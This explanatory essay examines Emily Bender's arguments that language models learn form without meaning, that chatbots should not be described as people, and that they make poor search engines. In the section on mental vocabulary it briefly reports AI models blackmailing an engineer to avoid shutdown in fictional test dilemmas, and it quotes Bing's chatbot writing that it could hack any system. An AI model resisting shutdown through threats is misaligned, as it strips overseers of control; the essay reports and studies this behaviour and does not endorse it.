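# Emily Bender's case against humanlike descriptions of chatbots and against language models as search engines

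## Bender's starting point: language models learn form, not meaning

Emily M. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington and one of the best-known critics of the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. She holds that a language model, the kind of program that runs these chatbots, handles the form of language (its strings of letters or sounds) but has no access to its meaning. She therefore argues publicly that companies and journalists should stop designing and describing chatbots as if they were people, and that chatbots make poor replacements for search engines.

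Bender earned a doctorate in linguistics at Stanford in 2000 and worked for a start-up on grammar engineering, which means writing the rules of a language as software. In 2005 she launched a master's program in computational linguistics at the university where she teaches. In *You Are Not a Parrot*, a New York Magazine profile, Weil (2023) describes Bender's surprise at how little people at language technology conferences knew about linguistics. Unlike many of her colleagues, Bender thought of language as something people do together to reach a joint understanding.

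### Training a language model

Developers start with a very large collection of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the right token would have received a higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. To produce text, the finished model picks a likely next token, adds it to the end and repeats the process. No one ever tells the model what a word refers to.

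A model at this stage makes a poor chatbot. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column in the magazine The Argument, describes asking GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, who was president in 1880. Instead of answering, GPT-2 continued the sentence with invented details about a president who resigned under fire, because in ordinary text a phrase like that is usually followed by more prose about the person.

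Companies therefore add further stages. In instruction tuning, they train the model to carry out a request rather than just continue its text. In reinforcement learning, people or a computer score the model's answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A computer can do the scoring when it can check the result, as in mathematics or programming. Developers now train many models on images as well. Bender first made her argument about models without this further training, and much of the later dispute concerns that difference.

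### The #BenderRule

Before the dispute over meaning, Bender spent a decade criticizing papers about "natural language" that studied only English without saying so. Around 2009, some researchers called a system "language independent" if its designers had not written any knowledge of a particular language into it. Bender disagreed in a 2009 workshop paper. As she recounts in a 2019 essay for the online magazine The Gradient, she argued that researchers who keep adjusting systems to do better on English tests may end up with ones that suit English in particular, even if nobody put English grammar in. In a longer version of the paper in 2011, she included a list of dos and don'ts that advised researchers to name the language they study, even if it is English, because leaving it out gives the work a "false veneer of language-independence".

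The advice did not catch on for years. On November 26, 2018, Bender, frustrated by papers that presented English datasets without naming English, tweeted to "Dear Computer Scientists" that "Natural Language" is not a synonym for "English". In March and May 2019, four researchers (Nathan Schneider, Yuval Pinter, Robert Munro and Andrew Caines) independently coined the name "Bender Rule" or "Bender Clauses". The names at first covered slightly different things, including a reviewer's habit of asking which languages the authors had tested. By June the rule had become "always name the language you're working on".

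Most of the reasons in the essay are practical. English writers put spaces between words, while software for Chinese, Japanese or Thai has to work out where each word ends. English words change form relatively little, and their order is fairly rigid. English also has far more data. In August 2019 one catalog listed 961 resources for English and another 121 for American English. German came next with 216, and most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages had very few. In surveys Bender collected of major conferences between 2004 and 2016, English accounted for 55 to 90 percent of the work, depending on the conference and the way of counting. She thought reviewers were making this worse by marking down work on other languages as "language specific" while treating work on English as general.

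Ducel, Fort and colleagues (2022), in *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, measured how many authors follow the rule. They collected nearly 14,000 papers from LREC, a conference on language resources, from 2000 to 2020, and from ACL, the field's leading general conference, from 1979 to 2020. They labeled nearly 1,000 papers by hand and built two programs to label the rest. At LREC, 80 to 90 percent of papers complied, compared with 60 to 70 percent at ACL. These figures were stable over the years except for a rebound at ACL in 2020, which the team thought might reflect Bender's essay. The audit ends in 2020, so only one year of data supports that explanation.

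### The argument of 2020

The rule targets researchers who study one language and draw conclusions about all of them. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, criticized a bigger overclaim. Researchers had begun to write that models such as Google's BERT "understand" or "comprehend" text. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning, however much text it gets.

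Their argument depends largely on how they define form and meaning. Form is anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent a speaker can convey with e. Understanding means recovering i from e. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a real window in a world that the speaker and listener share.

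Conventional meaning, the part that stays the same whenever anyone uses the expression, lies between the two. A listener works out the conventional meaning first, then uses what they know about the speaker and the situation to guess the intent. In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) illustrated the gap between conventional meaning and intent with a short conversation. Someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella, asks if it is raining, and hears "yes". They conclude that the other person thinks they should take the umbrella, but the other person denies having said that.

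With these definitions in place, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning connects form to something outside language.
2. A language model, which Bender and Koller define as any system trained only to predict strings, receives nothing except form.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information for a learner to work out the connection.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

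The first two premises are nearly true by definition. The third is a substantive claim about what a learner could infer, and Bender and Koller defend it mainly with thought experiments.

In the best-known of these, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A hyperintelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. It has never seen the things they write about. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

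O can handle small talk, since its replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions and asks for suggestions. O cannot build one because it does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But it has noticed that B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" after similarly worded messages, so it sends that. A may well be happy with the reply. Bender and Koller argue that A supplies all of the reply's meaning, because A assumes it comes from a person with something to say.

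Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. To help, O would have to connect the words to real sticks and a real bear, and then reason about them. Bender and Koller conclude that O would fail at this. They also typed a similar plea into GPT-2, which generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

A second thought experiment uses the programming language Java instead of English. Suppose a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on the website GitHub but never sees what any program does with an input, and is then asked to run a program. Bender and Koller admit that the test is ridiculous and say this is their point, because the training data leave out what running a program requires.

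They also draw on research with children. Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes can pick up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Learning seems to depend on joint attention, where child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. This is good evidence about how people learn, but weaker evidence about what a very different kind of learner could extract from far more text.

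The thesis is also narrower than its reputation, because Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training data go beyond text, such as text paired with photographs or dialogues that come with some signal of whether the communication succeeded. They also accept that code on GitHub contains unit tests, which specify what output a piece of code should give, and that a learner able to interpret these tests would have partial access to meaning. They write that a system could conceivably learn meaning from such data, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend.

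The phrase most people associate with Bender, "stochastic parrot", came a year later in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). It describes a system that strings words together according to probabilities about how they combine, without any reference to meaning. The paper is at least as much about the environmental impact of large models and the biases in their poorly documented training data.

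Bender discussed the phrase "stochastic parrots" again in an interview with Gwendolyn Rak of IEEE Spectrum, dated June 30, 2026 in *Media*, Bender's list of her press coverage. According to *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, a summary on the news site AInauten, she said that she had never meant it as a label for all AI, only for large language models that generate text, and that it was not an insult.

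### Manning's and Bubeck's replies

Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, rejects the first premise. He told Weil that tying meaning to things in the world is a "narrow position", though not a completely invalid one. He prefers distributional semantics, which holds that the meaning of a word is "a description of the contexts in which it appears". On this view, a model trained on billions of words in context would have learned a good deal of meaning. When Weil asked him to define meaning, Manning said that was difficult. He and Bender also disagreed on a conference panel in July 2022, where he compared how children learn language to how a model learns from raw text, while she held that children learn through their relationships with caregivers.

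Bender and Koller had already answered a version of this. They wrote that the old slogan "meaning is use" is about people using words in the real world to communicate, and that patterns in a body of text only reflect that use. Word counts can also mislead about the world. They mention in passing that four-legged dogs are everywhere, but people seldom call them four-legged.

Manning's reply relies on a different definition, so it leaves the third premise unchallenged for anyone who prefers Bender's. A more direct objection starts from Bender and Koller's own description of text as a "projection" of what speakers intend. People can often infer something about an object from its shadow, especially if they have many shadows, and a learner might likewise infer a lot about the world from enough text. How much it could infer looks like a question to settle by experiment rather than by a thought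 experiment about an octopus.

Bender publicly debated Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, on March 25, 2025. Eliza Strickland of IEEE Spectrum moderated, and the magazine published an article about the debate that April, titled "The Great Chatbot Debate". According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender argued that it takes extraordinary evidence to show that a language model understands, and that the data needed to check the claim must not be hidden. In her view, sensible output mostly shows how closely a system models its training data.

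Bubeck answered that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder". He agreed that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, do not demonstrate understanding, and said one has to probe a system to see how deep it can go. But he pointed out that within a couple of years models had moved from high-school mathematics to problems that no person could solve alone. He thought they might make breakthroughs in mathematics, and that people would not accept these until they fully understood them.

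### Systems trained on more than text

The column in The Argument objects on technical grounds that "stochastic parrot" describes the product of the first training stage, while almost all the intelligent behavior that users see comes from later stages. The columnist had used Claude to modify a video game. When the game crashed, Claude found a screenshot of the error on the computer, worked out the cause and fixed it. Even some sympathetic writers have moved away from the parrot image. The blogger behind Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks* did so for agentic systems, which carry out tasks over many steps.

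In her Oxford encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender still maintains that today's chatbots, like the rule-based programs of the 1960s, fundamentally only manipulate linguistic form, though she grants that they are more complex. She also discusses training on human ratings there, as an example of the badly paid labor behind AI products.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper. Developers now train models on images with text, on people's judgments of whether an answer was good, and on code and mathematics whose results a computer checks. Those additions closely resemble the photographs, success signals and unit tests that Bender and Koller exempted. To apply the old conclusion to current chatbots, Bender needs to explain why the exemptions no longer count. One possible reason appears in Bender's February 2026 lecture: communication is a joint activity, and nobody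 designs machines to be in a relationship or to make meaning together with someone. That may be right, but it is a different objection from missing data. Developers could not answer it with more images or ratings, or with good performance on a task.

Her claims about performance are easier to test, and they have held up badly. Bender and Koller expected a system trained only on form to fail any sufficiently sensitive test. Bender went further in a November 2024 lecture at Harvey Mudd College. *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, a report in the student newspaper The Student Life, quotes her as saying that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and comparing it to a Magic 8 ball.

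On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it with computer checks, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes him as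 saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Neither chance nor copying can explain this, since the checker rejects any proof with an invalid step and there was no earlier proof to copy. The speed of the certification also counts against Bubeck's guess about acceptance, because nobody reads 17 million lines in a day.

Whether Claude understood the proof is a separate question. Lean checks only form. It accepts a line that follows by rule from earlier ones, whatever anyone means by "prime number". A defender of Bender can fairly say that formal mathematics is the one place where a system needs only skill with form, so success there is weak evidence about meaning in ordinary conversation. But Bender and Koller used a less demanding standard for programming languages. They treated meaning there as the link between a program's inputs and its outputs, and a system that has learned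 this link knows how to run code. By that standard, a model that can write long, working programs has probably learned much of what those programs mean, with help from the kind of data Bender and Koller exempted.

The forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* says the parrot critique is refuted on some interpretations and still valid on others, and attributes the confusion to the lack of a clear definition. The ambiguity was already present in 2020, when Bender and Koller discussed translation programs that learn from separate texts in each language, with no translated examples. They wrote that if these programs ever became as accurate as ordinary translation software, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, but added that accurate translation might not require understanding. One could say the same about proving theorems or giving advice about bears. Someone who says it about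 every task can keep claiming that language models do not understand, but can no longer use that claim to predict what the models will fail to do.

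## The dispute over describing chatbots as if they were people

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post that LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot, was sentient. Lemoine had been testing whether it would produce hate speech. When he asked what it feared, the output described a deep fear of being shut down. Google said the evidence did not support his claim, put him on leave and dismissed him in July. Bender told Tiku that machines could now "mindlessly generate words" but that people had not learned to stop imagining a mind behind them.

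Bender's explanation is more about readers than software. Until recently, fluent text always came from a person, so people automatically look for a person's intent in it. This does not depend on models failing at anything, so their success in mathematics does not refute her argument.

She applied it again the next year to Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Kevin Roose of the New York Times had asked the chatbot emotional questions about its dark side, and it produced lines such as "I could hack into any system on the internet, and control it." Bender told Weil that one could respond as if there were an agent in there with ill will, which she called the Terminator fantasy, or one could notice that the technology strongly encourages people to imagine such an agent and ask why anyone designed it that way. She preferred the second response, which suits a chatbot that can do little but write, like Bing's.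 It is less adequate for current systems that can send email or run programs, because they may be able to carry out a threat they write, whether or not there is a mind behind it.

On December 4, 2022, four days after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." Reacting to the tweet in the profile, Bender said people want so badly to believe that language models are intelligent that they take themselves as the point of reference and "devalue that to match what the language model can do."

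### The charge of dehumanization

Strangers began asking Bender how they could know that she wasn't a stochastic parrot too. In a 2024 paper with the same title as her later lecture on dehumanization, Bender says she no longer has conversations with people who won't accept her humanity as an axiom. She adds that, as a white person in the United States, she had been privileged not to notice this kind of treatment before.

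Bender's working definition of dehumanization covers failing to perceive another person as fully human, acting in a way that expresses or implies this failure, and being subjected to such an act. "Fully human" means having all human rights, having an inner life and point of view equal to anyone else's, and being welcome as one's full self.

She then lists six ways the AI field dehumanizes people. The one closest to Altman's tweet is the metaphor of the brain as a computer, which is also used in reverse to describe the computer as a brain. Following the researchers Baria and Cross, Bender argues that the metaphor makes people seem simpler than they are and computers wiser. Her harshest example is a 2021 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. He used the writings of Helen Keller, who was Deafblind, and Daniel Kish, who is blind, to argue that no particular sense is necessary for forming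 concepts, so language models might form them too. Bender objects that this likens disabled people, specifically because of their disability, to something patently not human.

The other five are:

- software that claims to read traits such as criminality from faces or voices
- training data that researchers treat as a neutral picture of the world
- decisions handed to machines that stand outside human relationships
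- hidden, often grueling work by people who label data and moderate content
- the habit of depicting AI as white

These complaints are mostly about what companies and researchers do, and new vocabulary would not resolve them. For example, a badly paid data labeler gains little if the employer starts saying "probabilistic automation".

The charge against Altman is weaker than the one against face-reading software. He was also describing himself, and the idea that human speech also comes from prediction is a hypothesis about how brains work. Biologists do not deny anyone's rights by saying that people are animals. Agüera y Arcas's argument even depends on Keller having had a full set of human concepts. Bender's case is stronger when someone infers from such comparisons that a machine can take a person's place.

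Bender's position also carries a risk. DeVrio, Cheng and Egede (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, point out that all language is fundamentally human, and that efforts to define and change how human a machine seems can dehumanize some people. For example, claiming that real understanding requires sight or hearing would insult the same people Bender wants to defend.

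### The replacement vocabulary of 2026

Bender's remedy, developed with Nanna Inie of the IT University of Copenhagen and Peter Zukerman, is to change the words used to describe chatbots. The three published *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"* in the journal First Monday in February 2026. They put the responsibility on writers, who choose whether to use anthropomorphizing language, even though anthropomorphism itself happens in the mind of a perceiver.

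The idea goes back to 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized colleagues for using what he called wishful mnemonics, names that describe what programmers hope their software can do. Bender and Inie (2026) quote his advice in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, an op-ed for Tech Policy Press. McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He should instead call it "G0034" and see if he can convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

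The First Monday paper sorts anthropomorphizing language into eight categories, according to a summary on Glessmer's teaching blog, *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*. In June, Bender and Inie (2026) offered replacements for such language in a newsletter guide, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*. The table combines the categories with the replacements and merges the two categories on cognition.

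| Category | Humanlike wording | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition and its products | artificial intelligence; hallucination; the model shows bias | probabilistic automation; undesirable output; the model reflects bias |
| Emotion | ChatGPT struggles; I had to coax it | none, since they hold that computers have no emotions |
| Communication | prompt; answer; chatbot | text input; output; conversation simulator |
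| Agency | ChatGPT assisted students; AI agent | the students used ChatGPT; probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |
| Human roles | tutor; co-creator | a description of the tool and its function |
| Names and pronouns | Claude; who's right? | Anthropic's conversation simulator; is the machine output correct? |
| Biological metaphors | the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

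They expect three kinds of harm from the wording in the middle column. People will trust systems with unsuitable tasks, such as health advice. Responsibility will also shift from companies to products. Brookings shares this worry, because blame looks less clear if a system "decided" than if a company configured, tested and deployed it. The third harm is that calling software a tutor devalues human tutors' work.

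Some of the replacements are better than others. "The students used ChatGPT" is as plain as the original and more accurate about who did what. "Data is used in setting model weights" leaves out the developers who use the data, which defeats the purpose. "Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" is partly a joke about its acronym, and calling a product "unverified" judges it before anyone has examined it. Bender and Inie ask readers to suggest something better. They admit that some phrases are clunky, but they think it is no bad thing if people have to stop and consider what the technology does.

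A user might complain, "I asked Claude to compare the two leases, but it misunderstood my question and made up a clause." By their rules this becomes something like, "I entered a question about the two leases into Anthropic's conversation simulator, but the output did not fit the question and included a clause that is in neither lease." The new sentence names the company and removes the hint of dishonesty in "made up". Anyone with the leases can also check whether the clause is in either of them.

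The replacement wording adds eleven words and also loses information. "Misunderstood" suggests that the output would have suited some other question, so rephrasing might help, whereas "did not fit the question" is also true of a refusal or of gibberish. "Undesirable output", the official substitute for "hallucination", loses even more, because it could also describe an insult or a correct answer the user did not like. "False output" would have been an adequate substitute.

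The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell proposes a milder version of the same policy. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), she would replace "the AI system knows the answer" with "the AI system's output contains that answer". The review also describes how hard it is to find a neutral term. One group of researchers disliked "digital twin" for software that imitates a particular person and proposed "AI Simulation of an Individual Mind". Another group objected that the new term also implies more psychological accuracy than the software has.

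### Does the wording change what people think?

Bender helped run the first direct test of the claim about trust, and the results mostly did not support her. For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) recruited 954 people online and showed them eight pairs of fictional products, each pair from one genre, such as recommendation systems, drones, legal advice or language tutoring. Every product had two short sales pitches, one humanlike and one plain. In each pair, one product chosen at random appeared with its humanlike pitch and the other with its plain one. Participants then picked the product they would trust more for themselves, the one they thought would give its users better output, or both in turn.

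For personal trust, 2,544 choices (51 percent) went to humanlike descriptions and 2,441 to plain ones. If wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven (p = .14). On the question about output, the split was 2,529 to 2,439. Education, gender and knowledge of computers made no significant difference either. Age made a significant difference for personal trust, but the groups that stood out were small.

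The team had also varied the kind of humanlike wording. In the first round, it used words about cognition to describe recommendation systems and personal assistants, and 56.5 percent of personal-trust choices went to the humanlike version. In the second round, it used cognition words for tutoring and shopping apps instead, and the preference disappeared (49.8 percent). It described the recommendation systems and assistants with words about agency, and people again favored the humanlike version, choosing it 55 percent of the time. So the product seems to have mattered at least as much as the type of word.

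The comments explain why the wording had so little chance to affect people's choices. Many participants distrusted both products and chose the lesser evil, for instance software that moves goods over software that moves people. Because the survey forced a choice, it could not show whether humanlike wording made someone trust AI products more overall. The products did not exist, so participants saw no output, and they chose within moments. The survey could easily have missed a real effect of a percentage point or two.

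A few comments suggested that the plain wording, though more accurate, could also mislead people. One participant trusted an assistant with "automatic pattern matching" more than "any AI", not realizing that the phrase had replaced "artificial intelligence". Another expected a legal product to be more accurate because it did not use neural networks, but the description had only renamed them "weighted networks". Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, lists ease of communication among the reasons institutions give for using human terms, and these comments give that reason some support.

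In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a larger set of questions. They gave people in the United States seven or eight pages of real articles about language models or recommendation systems, edited to use either humanlike or plain language. In one passage, nobody understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", which the plain version replaces with "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about blame, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society. The 815 participants included in the analysis had passed a reading test. With both technologies combined, the data favored no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the last.

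To check that reading could change participants' views, the team gave 97 of them articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Their view of AI's social impact became clearly worse, and they lost confidence in safety testing, but the articles did not change how much they blamed users or developers. Opinions about blame may have been hard to change, so the study is weaker evidence against Bender's point about responsibility than against her point about general attitudes.

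Bender can also reply that participants had already been reading about "artificial intelligence" for years, and that an hour of plain prose could hardly undo that. That reply is reasonable, and she and Inie do say that new habits take persistence. It also means that a journalist who adopts their vocabulary should not expect any single article to make a difference.

Framing a whole product as a companion does affect how people see it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues showed 470 people either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far such models have each of 40 mental capacities. The companion group gave higher ratings than the others for emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62) and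 cognitive ones (5.00 against 4.47).

People who saw the tool video, however, trusted the models' output more (4.77) than people who saw the companion video (4.31). This complicates the case made by Bender and Inie, who recommend talking about software as a tool and warn that humanlike framing leads to misplaced trust. In a second experiment, with 604 people, the videos made no overall difference to how often participants accepted a fictional system's answers to factual questions. But those who had watched the machine video, which explained how a model generates text, accepted 57 percent of the answers that contradicted themselves, compared with 62 percent for all participants. Explaining how a model works may protect people better than changing the words used to describe it.

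### Humanlike design

Bender and Inie object not only to humanlike descriptions of chatbots but also to the chat window and the use of "I" and "me", which companies build into the product. Evidence on the effects of these features is mixed after one conversation and more worrying after a month.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), mostly from Google Research, ran two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries for *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. In the second, 2,400 people chatted for a few minutes with a version of GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version had a name, a human emoji, casual language, variable response times and a warm manner. People exchanged more messages with it than with the plainest version and rated it as more humanlike, but not as more competent or intelligent. In a game where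 people could entrust the chatbot with up to 100 points, they gave the two versions nearly the same number.

The results also varied by country. Brazilian participants reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, while one humanlike version reduced trust among Japanese participants. With about 100 people per version in each country, these differences are only suggestive. The experiment also did not study people who were ill, in debt or lonely, for whom misplaced trust would do the most damage.

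A chatbot's writing style seems to affect how human it appears more than its name and photo do. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compares eight chatbot designs and reports that humanlike writing raised perceived humanness, whereas a human name and photo added to machine-like writing had little effect.

The best evidence for Bender's concern comes from a much longer trial. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team made the model warmer or colder by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. The warm versions' replies included jokes, expressions of emotion, claims of past experiences and expressions of interest in a relationship with the user,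 while the cold versions' replies were formal and had none of these features.

By the end, people with a warm version saw it more as a friend and less as a tool, by 14 points on a scale of 100. They were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their wish for future AI companionship also grew. They were 11 points more likely to feel that AI seems conscious and 5 points more likely to believe that it is. A comparison group who had only one conversation showed no such change in belief. The warm versions brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health, and participants found them less engaging as the weeks went by. The effects peaked at moderate warmth, and the team estimates that a typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level.

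So a one-session experiment can miss effects that build up. This weakens the reassuring result from Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. It perhaps weakens the null results on wording too, although nobody has run a month-long trial of wording alone. Kirk and colleagues' result is also relevant to the LaMDA affair, because if a designer can change users' beliefs about machine consciousness by changing a model's tone, a user's strong impression of a mind is poor evidence that the model has one.

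### The case for mental vocabulary

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the classic defense of describing machines in mental terms. He distinguished three ways to predict what a complex system will do. One can work out its mechanics (the physical stance), ask what it is built to do (the design stance), or treat it as having beliefs and goals and ask what would be rational for it to do (the intentional stance). With a chess computer, the physical stance is hopeless in practice and the design stance is slow, but assuming that the computer wants to win and can see the threat to its queen gives a good prediction in seconds. For Dennett, this success justifies the mental vocabulary, without first settling whether there is something extra inside the machine.

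Weil also mentions the intentional stance, but as the everyday assumption that speakers mean what they say, which chatbots exploit. Dennett's own version counts against Bender's case, because it justifies saying "it misunderstood the question" if that description helps a user get a better answer.

Research on training gives this some support. Anthropic had found that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) then trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehavior on one of the fictional-dilemma tests fell to about zero, even though the training cases were about other people's choices. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also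 helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

Someone who thinks in terms of character would expect this result, since a person who comes to care about the reasons for good conduct tends to apply them in new situations. "The developers adjusted the weights to make certain text more likely" is also true, but it gives no reason to expect advice to carry over better than drill. The steering vector in the month-long trial is a similar case. The researchers started from a human trait, and adjusting a single pattern in the model produced jokes, warmth and personal disclosure together.

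Describing a model as having a character can also mislead people. A person with an honest character is usually honest both at work and at home. Anyone who expects the same consistency from a model because its developer says it has a good character may be wrong. The models that Anthropic trained on cases like the test behaved better on the test but no better in the audits. Bender and Inie warn about this kind of overestimate. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favor the language of character, because it sells Claude, a product with a person's name.

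McDermott's rule would apply to such cases one word at a time. He held a programmer guilty of wishful thinking "until proven innocent", so evidence could justify a name. Bender and Inie are stricter. They write that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent, so no result could justify the word. McDermott's version seems the better policy. It would probably allow "solved the problem" for a model that produces a checked proof, and "misunderstood" where the word helps people predict the next answer, but "cares about you" would still have no support.

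Whether chatbots have feelings is the hardest question in this dispute. In their guide, Bender and Inie treat it as obvious that computers have no emotional states, but some philosophers of mind consider the question open. In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), David Chalmers thought it somewhat unlikely that the models of the time were conscious, citing their lack of features such as senses and unified agency. He noted that developers might well add these features, and he took the possibility of conscious successors seriously. On that view, saying that a chatbot has no feelings also goes beyond the evidence, though it is a much safer claim than Lemoine's.

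Dennett found mental vocabulary useful but still objected to humanlike products. In *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, he called AI systems that pass as human the most dangerous artifacts in human history, and he wanted making them to carry penalties similar to those for counterfeiting money. He and Bender therefore largely agreed about how companies should build machines, though they disagreed about which words to use for them. The trials from 2025 and 2026 support their shared concern about design, since weeks with a warm, relationship-seeking chatbot changed people far more than a few pages of humanlike description did.

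## The dispute over using language models as search engines

Bender's criticism of AI search began as a reply to four Google researchers. In *Rethinking Search* (May 2021), Metzler, Tay and two colleagues proposed that a search engine should answer questions as an expert would. They argued that people with a question would rather ask an expert, but a search engine gives them a ranked list of documents that may contain the answer. The researchers wanted the system to do the work of reading through the list.

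Their example was the question "What are the health benefits and risks of red wine?" A search engine returns relevant pages with short extracts, while a language model of the time returned a fluent paragraph with no sign of where it came from or how complete it was. They imagined a system that would set out the evidence on both sides and link each claim to a source, as a good Wikipedia article does.

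An ordinary search engine indexes which words appear in which documents, retrieves candidates for a query and then ranks them. Metzler and colleagues wanted to combine all three steps in one model. They proposed training it on documents' identifiers as well as their text, so that it could cite a source for its claims. They called existing language models "dilettantes" because these learn that the sky is blue without learning which documents contain that claim.

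The proposal was more careful than its critics sometimes suggest. The researchers wanted answers to draw on authoritative sources, show a range of views and use plain language. They also wanted the system to translate when the best source was in a language the user could not read, since a list of ten links would be little help to that user. They admitted that language models make things up, and that nobody knew how to keep such a model up to date or remove a deleted document's content from it. They claimed that the system's answers might be as good as an expert's, but not that it would understand anything.

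That year, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demonstrated LaMDA, the chatbot that Blake Lemoine later called sentient. The company also presented MUM, a system meant to save people from running several searches for one task. In Google's example, a hiker who has climbed Mount Adams asks what to do differently to prepare for Mount Fuji.

### The technical and conceptual objections

Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the University of Washington, wrote a response with Bender that summer. In *Are We Ok With “Overviews” For Our Information Needs?*, Shah (2024) recalls that they had distinguished scholars in the field review it before submitting it to a conference. In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) objected separately to the technology and to the goal.

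The technical objection follows from Bender's argument about form and meaning. A model that has learned which words go together can write a plausible sentence that is false, and nothing in its design makes the sentence match the page it links to. Stanford HAI, a research institute that also responded to the Google paper, showed GPT-3 getting the year of Stanford's founding wrong. Shah and Bender made the stronger claim that "no reasoning is involved" when a language model answers an arithmetic question correctly. That claim looks weak now, given the mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026.

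Shah and Bender considered the conceptual objection more important. Besides getting answers, people search to learn their way around a subject, compare options and find out what they should have asked. A system built to deliver answers quickly could be accurate and still serve these other purposes badly. They added that the Google researchers had cited no evidence that anyone wanted expert-style answers, and called the idea "a technologist's dream".

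Demand for such systems has since appeared. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), 10 percent of respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used chatbots for news, up from the 7 percent the institute reported a year earlier. The popularity of chatbots rebuts the charge that nobody wanted them for this purpose, but people can like a tool even if they learn little from it.

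### Sixteen ways to look for information

To show what an answer machine would miss, Shah and Bender used a framework that Nicholas Belkin and colleagues developed in the 1990s. The framework describes any search by four choices, each with two options.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Method | searching for a known item | scanning a set of items |
| Goal | selecting items that fit a criterion | learning about an item or resource |
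| Mode of retrieval | specifying what one wants | recognizing it on sight |
| Resource | the information itself | a description of the information, such as who published it |

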